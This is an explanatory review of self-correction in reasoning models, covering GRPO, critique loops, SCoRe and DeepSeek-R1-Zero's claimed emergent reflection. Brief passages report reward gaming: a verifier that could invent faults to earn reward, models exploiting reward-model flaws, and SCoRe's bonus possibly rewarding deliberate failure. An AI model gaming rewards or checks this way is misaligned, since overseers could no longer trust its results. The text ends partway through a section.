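# Emergent self-refinement in reasoning models: does reinforcement learning produce it, or design?

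## What self-refinement inside a chain of thought is, and what "emergent" could mean

A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Many such models revise that text as they go. For example, a model asked for the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7 might multiply to get 192 and write that the remainder is 1. It then writes "wait, let me check", works out that 7 × 27 is 189, and changes its answer to 3.

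Engineers can build a procedure that forces a model to go back over its work like this, but some developers report that their models began doing so without one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described the habit developing in its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero during reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) gives a similar account of the image generator Muse Image. Whether these accounts are right depends a good deal on what their terms mean, so this section defines the terms first.

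Self-refinement is when a model revises its own draft within one chain of thought. If the revision fixes an error, as in the remainder example, it is self-correction. Reflection is a broader term for any passage in which a model examines what it has already written, whether or not it then changes anything. If the model had written 3 at first, then "wait, let me check", then 3 again, that would be reflection without refinement.

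Researchers do not always distinguish checking an answer from changing it. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes both in its definition of self-reflection, the ability to revisit, evaluate and revise. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates them and notes that a model can fluently produce "Let me recheck" without changing wrong answers or keeping right ones. The distinction matters because such phrases are easy to count. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a version of the open model OLMo-3, after reinforcement learning, continue partial solutions. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of cases with a planted arithmetic error and in 25.4% of cases with no error.

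### What reinforcement learning reinforces

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example outputs. Developers call this fine-tuning a cold start when they use it to teach a format or behaviour before reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs rather than copying examples. A verifier (a program or another model) scores them, and training shifts the model towards the outputs that scored well. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer or image. On the remainder problem, it would be 1 for an answer of 3 and 0 for anything else, regardless of the preceding text.

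The algorithm behind much of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model generates a group of outputs, 64 of them in that first application, and each output gets a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for each output, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

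Suppose the model makes four attempts at the remainder problem, and one ends in 3 while the others go wrong. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The successful attempt lies 0.75 above the mean and each failure lies 0.25 below it. The squared deviations are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625, which average 0.1875, and the square root of that is about 0.433. So the success gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. (This divides the sum of squares by the size of the group, a convention that *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a paper on locating features in medical images, writes out in full. Dividing by three instead of four would give 1.5 and −0.5.)

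Training then adjusts the network so that tokens in outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in outputs with a negative advantage become less likely. The strength of the adjustment depends on the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much the model gains from changing a lot in a single update, and a penalty discourages it from becoming too different from a fixed reference copy of itself.

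The most important detail for self-refinement is that every token in an output gets the same advantage. GRPO with an outcome reward has no explicit mechanism for assigning credit to individual steps (*VeriGate*, 2026). If the successful attempt reached 3 on its first pass, wrote "wait, let me check", then repeated the division and confirmed the result, the check didn't change the answer. Its tokens still get the same +1.73 as the division that produced the answer. Likewise, if an attempt corrects an early mistake but then miscopies the final digit, all its tokens get −0.58, including those in the correction.

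Over many problems, GRPO should make a phrase like "wait, let me check" more common only to the extent that attempts containing it do better than attempts without it. In this way, an outcome reward could favour revision without scoring it directly. If all four attempts contained the phrase, training would push its probability up once by 1.73 and down three times by 0.58, and the pushes would roughly cancel. But they cancel only on average, and in a finite run a phrase that does nothing can still become more common by chance. A rise in reflective wording during training is therefore weak evidence that the reflection improves the answers.

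*DeepSeekMath* also describes process supervision, an alternative in which a second model scores each reasoning step, so tokens in the same output can receive different advantages. The developers' claims about emergence are more striking when training rewarded only the outcome, because nobody graded the steps.

GRPO also needs variety within the group. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) makes the general point that learning stalls when the sampled outputs are too alike. Because the samples come from the model itself, GRPO cannot directly reinforce a revision that the model never produces.

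### Four questions about origin

"Emergent" has at least three uses in this literature. *DeepSeek-R1* applies it first to abilities that appear once a model is large enough, and then to reasoning patterns that develop during reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues apply it to pretraining: on their account self-reflection "already emerges" there, if rarely. Meta applies it to something that nobody designed. These uses can pull against each other, because a behaviour that emerged in pretraining cannot also have appeared for the first time in reinforcement learning. Four narrower questions are easier to answer with evidence:

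1. Did engineers impose the loop at run time?
2. Did training show the model examples of revision?
3. Did the reward pay for revising as such?
4. Did the model already revise before reinforcement learning?

The remainder problem shows why we should ask about run time separately. It is simplified from a trace in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), where the model also said that 192 leaves a remainder of 1 and then corrected this to 3. Between the two answers, however, the researchers told the model, in a fixed instruction, that the solution might contain an error and asked for a rewrite. They had therefore decided in advance that there would be a second look, whereas in the opening example the model's own output started it. A procedure like theirs, in which engineers make one or more models draft, criticise and revise,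 is called a critique loop.

It can be hard to establish whether a model was shown revisions during training. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions full of second thoughts counts, but a model that skipped that stage may still have seen examples in the data used to train its base model. Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" across the released checkpoints of OLMo-3. The model used it 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning that starts from the finished base model therefore starts with that habit already present, even without supervised fine-tuning.

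Kou and colleagues also looked at 18 models that they or other teams had trained by reinforcement learning from base models that lacked the word "wait". The models' accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never used the word. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning seldom introduces it. It is much weaker evidence about revision itself because, as the researchers note, a model can revise without writing "wait".

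A reward can be given for results or for revision itself. An outcome reward credits a revision only when it changes the result. Kumar and colleagues added a bonus for progress between the first attempt and the second, after finding that reinforcement learning on final correctness alone tended to collapse, with the model learning to produce its best answer first and then change little or nothing. So an outcome reward can favour getting the answer right the first time just as well as revising, because a correct first answer scores no worse than a corrected one.

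Zhu and colleagues looked for reflection before reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model. On the MATH500 set of mathematics problems, it reflected on its own in about 0.6% of cases. They then took solutions by a reasoning model, cut each one off just before the word "wait", and gave the pretrained model the text up to the cut. It then reflected in 18.6% of cases. The reasoning model had learned a style full of such pauses, so the 18.6% measures how often the pretrained model continues that style when given an example of it.

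Even a 0.6% rate of reflective outputs may be enough for GRPO to reinforce them. If the rate were the same on every problem, a group of 64 samples would contain at least one reflective output about a third of the time. Training can then make a very rare behaviour common if it increases reward, and the finished model may appear to have acquired a new behaviour when it already had it before training.

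The four answers can support a weaker claim, that the behaviour is undesigned, or a stronger one, that it is also new. It is undesigned if engineers imposed no loop, showed no examples and gave no bonus reward for it. To be new, it must also have been absent from the base model. A statement such as Meta's "We didn't design this behavior" makes only the weaker claim, but readers can easily take it to mean the stronger one.

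### Whether revising helps

Whether a behaviour helps is a separate question from where it came from. A model could learn to revise its reasoning with no help from its designers and get worse as a result, or learn to do so entirely from examples and improve.

Revision can do two things to an answer's correctness. The repair rate is the share of wrong first attempts that end up right, and the damage rate is the share of right first attempts that end up wrong. With *p* for first-attempt accuracy, the change in accuracy is

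gain = (1 − *p*) × repair rate − *p* × damage rate

If *p* is 0.6, the repair rate is 0.3 and the damage rate is 0.1, the model first gets 60 out of 100 problems right. Revision repairs 12 of the 40 wrong answers and damages 6 of the 60 right ones, so 66 end up right and accuracy rises by 0.06. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls the equation an exact accounting identity, not an empirical model, because it has to hold for any before-and-after results on a fixed set of problems.

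Because the repair and damage rates are weighted by *p*, revision helps only if the repair rate exceeds the damage rate multiplied by *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Reitich points out that this multiplier is 3 when first-attempt accuracy is 0.75 and 19 when it is 0.95. It grows because a more accurate model has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. With the rates in the example above, a model that starts at 0.9 loses 0.06 in accuracy by revising, the same amount the weaker model gained.

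Measured cases follow the same pattern. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used an equivalent formula and tested models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, by asking each question twice. Kumar and colleagues report repairs and damage as shares of all problems. To convert their figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash, before they trained it, into the rates used here, we divide repairs by the share of first attempts that were wrong and damage by the share that were right.

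| Case | First-attempt accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Same rates, stronger model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct (Yang and colleagues) | 0.710 | 0.449 | 0.083 | +0.071 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Yang and colleagues) | 0.936 | 0.239 | 0.032 | −0.015 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.526 | 0.097 | 0.300 | −0.112 |

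GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than Llama3-8B-Instruct did, but its accuracy still fell. With an initial accuracy of 93.6%, it needed to correct about 47% of its wrong answers to break even, and it corrected 24%. These 2024 results come from critique loops, and none of the three models is a reasoning model in the present sense, so the results illustrate the arithmetic but provide little evidence about what current models do unprompted.

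The two rates also vary with the prompt, even for the same model. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for errors, instead of just giving it the question again, its repair rate on GSM8K rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but its damage rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. Under the identity, these changes turn the seven-point gain into a loss of about two points.

To apply the identity inside a single chain of thought, a researcher must also decide where the first attempt ends. A critique loop marks that point, but a chain of thought may contain several candidate answers, some of them half-finished, so the researcher has to choose which one counts as the draft.

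### Models that can inspect their own images

To refine a picture, a model must also be able to examine what it has drawn. A conventional image generator turns a prompt into a picture but cannot take that picture back in and describe what is wrong with it. A unified multimodal model is one network that both interprets and generates images. It accepts text and pictures in any order and can produce both, so a finished draft can go back in as input with the original prompt. The model can then examine its draft using the same abilities it uses to answer questions about a photograph. Its chain of thought can run from a plan in words to a first picture, a written diagnosis and a second picture.

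A model that can inspect its own output may still miss a fault in it. In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the unified model BAGEL an image it had generated of a hand holding scissors, with a badly placed shadow on the wall behind. When asked whether the picture matched the prompt, BAGEL answered that it did. When told that the picture contained mistakes and asked to find them, it identified the shadow. The researchers conclude that looking for errors activates an understanding the model already has. That is plausible, but it rests on one example, and a model told to expect mistakes may well report one in a good picture too. In the terms of the identity, the second prompt could raise both the repair rate and the damage rate.

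GRPO applies to these models with little change. Huang and colleagues compute the reward from the final image alone and apply one shared advantage to both the written diagnosis and the image that follows it. A mistaken diagnosis that precedes a better image therefore gets the same credit as an accurate one. They also give the lowest reward in the group to any revision that fails to improve on the initial image. Their training has no cold-start stage to show the model example revisions, but the task itself requires a revision and the reward depends on whether it improves the image.

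## Critique loops built by design

Engineers have made models revise their own work in two main ways. They can impose a critique loop at run time, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or train the model to correct itself, with a reward that depends on the correction. These systems are a useful baseline for claims of emergence because they show how much designers had to supply before revision helped.

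### Self-Refine and Reflexion

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a single language model write, criticise and rewrite. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. The program gives the model a task, and the model writes a draft.
2. The program sends the task and the draft back with a request for feedback. The request includes examples of good feedback, which point to a particular fault and propose a fix.
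3. If the feedback meets a stopping condition, such as a high enough score, the program returns the latest draft.
4. Otherwise the program sends the model every draft and critique so far, asks for a new draft and goes back to step 2. It allows at most four rounds.

Across seven tasks and three models, the average improvement was about 20 percentage points, but it varied widely by task. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%. For dialogue, judges preferred GPT-4's refined reply 74.6% of the time and its first draft 25.4% of the time, which the researchers count as a gain of 49.2 points. This method inflates the average because the two figures are shares of the same vote. On school maths problems, GPT-4 rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 did not improve.

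ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good, which left nothing to rewrite and explains the maths result. When the model learned from an outside source whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. The models could often fix a mistake once they knew about it, but the loop gave them no reliable way to find mistakes.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an Actor attempts the task and a separate Evaluator scores the attempt. A Self-Reflection model then reads the attempt and the score and writes a note on what went wrong. The program stores the note, usually keeping one to three, and the Actor tries the task again with the stored notes in its context. The loop ends when the Evaluator passes an attempt.

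The Evaluator can be crude. In a set of simulated household tasks, one version flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With that rule, the system completed 130 of 134 tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the Evaluator compared each answer with the reference answer, and the Actor retried only the questions it had got wrong. The Actor could not change a correct answer, so the damage rate was zero by construction and any repair counted as a gain.

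The notes still helped. In baseline runs without them, the agents retried failed questions and solved none. Notes also added eight points over showing the model its previous attempt. Shinn and colleagues call self-reflection an "emergent property" of language models, which is fair if it means that nobody trained the model specifically to write such notes. But the engineers decided when the model would reflect, and they used the answer key to tell it that it had failed.

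### Prompted correction without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction with and without access to the correct answer. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to judge for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

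| Model and test | Single attempt | Loop with answer key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Without the answer key, every score in the table fell. The GPT-4 results come from samples of 200 questions, so a four-point drop is only eight questions, and no single drop proves much. Llama-2, however, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two rounds. The wording of the request also mattered. After one round, Llama-2 scored 58.0% with a milder prompt and 43.5% with the default one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and suggest that a request for review can itself lead a model to abandon a good answer.

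"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" raises two further objections to earlier successes. The first is that, in the task of writing a sentence around given concepts, the feedback request contained requirements missing from the original instruction. When the original instruction included them, a single attempt scored 81.8%, and running the loop afterwards lowered the score to 75.1%. The second is that another method can do better with the same number of responses. Letting copies of a model debate each other raised GSM8K accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. A critique loop should have to outperform other uses of the same amount of computation, and many papers do not make that comparison.

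These findings are about models from 2023 and no longer hold for prompting in general. In *BiVerify* (2026), Zou, Zhao and colleagues ran Self-Refine on 170 competition maths problems with newer models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, in seven configurations. Accuracy rose in five, stayed the same in one and fell in one, for an average gain of 6.6 points. GPT-5.4 mini with its thinking mode off (without a long chain of thought before the answer) improved from 22.9% to 39.4%.

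The exception was DeepSeek-V4 Flash with thinking on, whose score fell from 88.8% to 83.5% with Self-Refine. The drop is only nine problems out of 170, but three other prompted loops in the same test, including one modelled on Reflexion, also lowered the score. To keep the score at 88.8%, a loop must fix wrong answers at about eight times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and the model had presumably already caught its easier mistakes. With thinking off, the same model scored 44.1%, and Self-Refine raised that only to 50.6%. For this model, a long chain of thought raised the score far more than an imposed loop did, although the comparison does not separate the effect of revision from everything else in that chain.

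Results are similar for smaller reasoning models. *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that a prompted self-check raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.4 points and left that of a 7-billion-parameter model unchanged.

Better-designed loops get better results. Zou and colleagues propose a loop that first tests the candidate answer against the conditions of the problem, then checks the reasoning claim by claim, using algebra software for exact calculations. It accepts an answer only if the same version passes both checks. Across all seven configurations, it corrected 40.3% of wrong answers and made 4.1% of right ones wrong, for a gain of 20.1 points. The gain was zero for DeepSeek-V4 Flash with thinking on.

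### Separate critics for images

Conventional image generators cannot inspect their own pictures, so engineers connected them to models that could.

In *Self-correcting LLM-controlled Diffusion Models* (2023), by Wu, Lian and colleagues, a language model extracts the required objects from the prompt, and a detector draws a box around each one it finds in the image. A second language model compares the boxes with the prompt and proposes a corrected layout. Ordinary code then turns the differences between the detected and corrected layouts into edits, which can add, delete or move an object, or change an attribute such as colour. An image model makes those edits, and the cycle repeats until the two layouts match or a set number of rounds is reached.

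One round of correction raised the accuracy of pictures from the image generator DALL-E 3 from 52.0% to 78.5%. Most of the gain came from prompts about what should be absent, where accuracy rose from 25% to 90%. On prompts about colours and other attributes, it rose by only six points. The test covered errors that a list of labelled boxes can represent. Such a list would not include a misplaced shadow, like the one BAGEL overlooked in the scissors picture. A different image model made the edits, so DALL-E 3 did not correct its own pictures.

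Later systems gave the critic more freedom. In *GenArtist* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues used a multimodal language model to control a library of existing image tools. The model breaks a complicated request into parts and plans a tree of generation, editing and correction steps, with a check after each step. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026) describes a simpler system with a critic, a generator and an editor, none of which needs extra training.

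ReflectionFlow, by contrast, needed specially trained parts. In *From Reflection to Perfection*, Zhuo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that no existing diffusion model (the usual kind of image generator) could accurately improve its previous picture using a written criticism. They therefore fine-tuned the image model FLUX.1-dev on a million examples, each containing a flawed image, a better one and a text explaining how to get from one to the other. The open model Qwen2.5-VL, when used as the critic, often described faults that were not there, so the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 write 227,000 careful comparisons and trained a better critic on those. The finished system beat a search over random starting points, a form of best-of-N (producing N independent outputs and keeping the one judged best), using the same amount of computation. It belongs to both of this section's categories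 because engineers imposed the loop and also trained the model on examples of revision.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the critic. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) tests refinement on code for web pages, where a vision model can look at the result. When the code model refined its work without a critic, its score improved by only 1.5%. The benefit also tends to come early. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), a language model rewrites the prompt, a fixed image model renders it, and Gemini either passes the picture or criticises it. Further rounds add little once the main errors are gone.

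*GenAgent* (2026) combines a loop designed by engineers with a model's own choice about whether to continue. A multimodal model calls an image tool, judges the picture and either finishes or writes a new prompt, up to a maximum number of rounds. A user who saw only the sequence of pictures could not tell this system from a model that had learned to revise its work without a designed loop, so outsiders depend on developers to say whether they imposed one at run time.

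### SCoRe: training the second attempt

Kumar and colleagues tried to fix the judging problem by training Gemini 1.5 Flash to make good use of a second attempt without any hint about whether the first was right. They began with imitation, fine-tuning the model on its own two-attempt traces in which a wrong answer became right. After this training, the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell by 14.2 points between the first and second attempts, compared with 11.2 before. All the training traces began with a wrong answer, so the model had no examples of keeping a correct one.

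Adding traces in which both answers were right turned the loss into a gain of 0.4 points. The researchers also made artificial traces by pairing wrong responses with right ones, which gave a gain of 1.8 points. When they added right-to-right pairs to that set, the model became too reluctant to change its answers. On the test problems, it corrected no wrong answers and made no right answers wrong.

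Another weakness of imitation was that the traces contained the original model's mistakes, while the model's own mistakes changed as it trained. It got better at correcting the fixed set of old first attempts and worse at correcting its new ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch because the model always practises on its own current output. But rewarding only a correct second attempt led to the collapse described earlier. Both attempts improved without the gap between them widening, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

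The researchers' solution, which they call SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and heavily penalises any drift in the first attempt away from the original model's behaviour:

objective = reward of second attempt − β × drift of first attempt

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Since the first attempts have to stay about as bad as they were, the main way left to earn more reward is to improve on them. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

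bonus = α × (reward of second attempt − reward of first attempt)

Suppose α is 2. The second attempt then scores 3 (1 + 2) if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if both answers are wrong, and −2 if it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Adding the first attempt's reward gives a total of 3 for a corrected answer but only 2 for an answer that was right both times. In principle, this could encourage a model to fail on purpose and then recover. There is no sign that it did, because first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

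The trained model's second attempt reached 64.4%, a gain of 4.4 points over its first. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points is the change from the original 11.2-point loss to this gain. The repair rate rose from 9.7% to 14.5%, while the damage rate fell from 30.0% to 2.3%. So on maths, SCoRe mostly taught the model not to change right answers to wrong ones. It did more repair on the programming benchmark HumanEval, where the second attempt gained 12.2 points and fixed about a third of the programs that had failed.

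SCoRe also passed Huang and colleagues' test of whether self-correction beats majority voting when both use the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using 16 for first attempts and 16 for corrections raised it by 10.5 points.

The most relevant result on emergence comes from a comparison run that trained the model with an ordinary reward on a single attempt. Its first answers became slightly better than SCoRe's, at 61.8%, but accuracy still fell by 2.4 points when it was asked for a second attempt. Rewarding correct answers did not also teach the model to improve them on a second attempt. However, the experiment only covers second attempts made on instruction, and a model might still learn to revise within one long chain of thought. The evidence for each ingredient of SCoRe is weaker. Removing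 the bonus cut the gain from 4.4 to 2.6 points, a difference of nine problems out of 500.

### Later ways of rewarding correction

SCoRe rewards improvement between two attempts. Later methods credit each attempt separately, reward only the text of the reflection, or reward accurate self-assessment.

*Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) gives each attempt separate credit. The model gets up to K attempts at a problem, with pass/fail feedback from an external verifier after each one. Ordinary GRPO gives every attempt the same credit, so a successful second attempt also reinforces the failed first one. Scoring each attempt on its own result removes this problem but puts too much weight on early attempts. The method therefore multiplies each attempt's credit by the estimated chance that all later attempts would fail. If a second attempt would succeed 60% of the time, the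 first gets a weight of 0.4, because a first-attempt success often only saves a retry.

On MATH, this gave the highest share of problems solved within two attempts, mainly because second attempts improved, but the curves come from single training runs. The proof that the weighting is unbiased also assumes that the content of earlier attempts doesn't affect later ones, which is false for a model that learns from its mistakes. As in Reflexion's HotpotQA test, the verifier ends the process at the first success, so the model never has to decide whether a right answer needs changing.

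ScRPO trains a model to analyze its own mistakes. During normal GRPO training, Li and colleagues save wrong answers to problems that the model solves between 33% and 66% of the time. Every five training steps, they show the model some of these answers, tell it they were wrong, and ask for an analysis followed by a corrected solution. The reward depends on the corrected solution but is applied only to the analysis tokens, so training reinforces whatever analysis led to a right answer.

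Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 64.8% for the smaller model, compared with 62.5% under plain GRPO. For the larger model it rose from 74.6% to 77.8%, compared with 76.4% under GRPO. The gains over GRPO are modest, at 2.3 and 1.4 points. The benchmarks measure how well the models solve problems, which is not quite the same as how well they check their own answers. In training, the answer shown to the model was always identified as wrong, so the model got no practice in telling right answers from wrong ones.

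DeepSeek made that judgement part of the reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a model to write mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. They first trained a verifier to score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, using grades from human experts. The verifier could earn the full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly but inventing its faults, so they trained another model to check whether the faults it named were real.

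The proof writer must then produce a proof and an assessment of that proof. Provided the format is right, its reward is

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The model's assessment of its own proof scores well if its mark matches the verifier's and the faults it identifies are real. A worthless proof scores 0 if the model presents it as perfect and 0.24 if the model assesses it accurately. A correct proof that the model recognises as correct scores 1. Revision is not rewarded directly, but a model that can find its own faults can score higher by fixing them before it finishes, and the prompt also includes an instruction to do so.

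The same company had reported that reflection developed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero from rewards for final answers. Here Shao and colleagues write that such training "does not naturally develop the models' ability to verify proof validity". Their model readily declared proofs correct even when the external verifier could easily find flaws in them. Both statements can be true, because rechecking a calculation is a different skill from judging a proof. But together they suggest that whatever final-answer rewards produced in the earlier model did not extend to reliable self-assessment in general.

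DeepSeekMath-V2 still uses imposed loops on hard problems. In the simpler version, a program keeps sending the model its previous proof and assessment until the model gives itself full marks or runs out of attempts. The version that uses the most compute starts with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then refines the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. This version solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded those proofs, but the project's own verifier measured the reported gains from the simpler loop, and it could miss the same errors as the model it helped to train.

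### The three kinds of revision compared

The last column of this table follows the developers' own accounts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Muse Image.

| | Imposed loop | Trained correction | Claimed emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when to check | Engineers, usually after every draft | Engineers, through a fixed second attempt (SCoRe) or a required self-assessment (DeepSeekMath-V2) | The model, partway through its chain of thought |
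| Who judges the draft | The same model (Self-Refine), an answer key or rule (Reflexion), or a separate critic (image pipelines) | The model itself in SCoRe and DeepSeekMath-V2; an external verifier in *Learning to Correct* | The model itself |
| What training rewards | Usually nothing, as the weights stay fixed; ReflectionFlow's image model learns from examples | Progress between attempts, a reflection that leads to a right answer, or an accurate self-assessment | The quality of the result |
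| When it stops | When the judge is satisfied or the rounds run out | After the second attempt (SCoRe), at the first pass (*Learning to Correct*), or at a perfect self-score (DeepSeekMath-V2), with a cap on attempts | When the model finishes its output or reaches a length limit |
| What it costs at run time | Two extra model calls per round in Self-Refine; image pipelines add detectors, critics and new renderings | One extra attempt in SCoRe; thousands of model calls in DeepSeekMath-V2's largest search | A longer chain of thought, including any extra pictures |

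## The DeepSeek-R1-Zero report and the checks on its base model

The designers of critique loops had to supply a reviewer, a second attempt or a reward for improvement. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero had started to check and revise its reasoning without any of them. This is the best-known claim that reinforcement learning produced self-refinement, but OpenAI had made a similar one when it announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. It said that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to recognise and correct its mistakes. OpenAI did not describe the base model, the training data or the reward in any detail, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users, so outsiders could not investigate where the behaviour came from.

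DeepSeek's claim is much easier to check because the company released R1-Zero and its base model for others to run. It also let outside scientists examine its models before the work appeared in *Nature*. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, in Science News, calls this rare for an AI company.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers normally fine-tune such a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) adds that human solutions often leave out explicit reflection and checking.

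DeepSeek put every problem in a fixed template with instructions to reason first, then answer, and to put each part in its own pair of tags. The template had no instruction to check the work. The problems covered maths, programming, science and logic, and a program could check every answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

The reward for each output was

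reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference or, for programming problems, whether the code passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the response used the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because it had seen models exploit flaws in them during long training runs.

GRPO then compared 16 outputs for each of the 32 problems in a step, which comes to about 5.3 million outputs over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek limited each output to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when it doubled the limit.

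The case for emergence rests on R1-Zero alone, because DeepSeek gave the later, more polished DeepSeek-R1 a cold start on thousands of examples and preferred ones that contained reflection and verification. The *Nature* supplement attributes R1's vivid first-person reasoning mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew steadily longer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the extra text as verification, reflection and the exploration of other approaches.

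To measure this, DeepSeek asked three people to choose words that suggest reflection, then counted those words in R1-Zero's responses throughout training. The total rose five- to sevenfold. The list of ten includes "mistake", "verify" and "wrong", but also "but" and "however", which often appear in text that contains no reflection. The word "wait" followed a different pattern. R1-Zero hardly used it early on, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000.

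DeepSeek calls this sudden rise an "aha moment" and illustrates it with one passage. The model has to find the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x* for *a* > 1. It squares the equation twice and gets a fourth-degree polynomial. After some lines that DeepSeek omits, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

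In the printed excerpt, the model reflects but does not visibly correct anything. The algebra before the interruption is right, and the model starts over by repeating the same first step. The omitted lines may contain a mistake, and the restart may have led to a better method, but the excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer.

A longer length limit may well also account for part of the spike in the use of "wait" that made the change in the model's behavior look like a sudden discovery. DeepSeek doubled the limit at step 8,200 and credits the increase with a jump in both accuracy and response length. An output that reaches the limit before giving an answer earns no accuracy reward, so the old limit would have discouraged the longest chains of thought, including those with the most revision. The new limit cannot account for the occasional use of "wait" some thousands of steps earlier.

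### Reflection in base models

Within days of the release, several teams reported "aha moments" in small models. Zeng, Huang and colleagues saw self-reflection appear after a few steps of training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the example problem from that report to Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning, and the model already corrected itself.

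They also collected 40,000 answers from each of several base models, using 500 maths questions and a range of randomness settings. They searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again", but left out "wait" because it often appeared without reflection. The phrases appeared in answers from models in the Qwen2.5, Rho-Math and DeepSeek-Math families, but not in those from Llama-3.1-8B.

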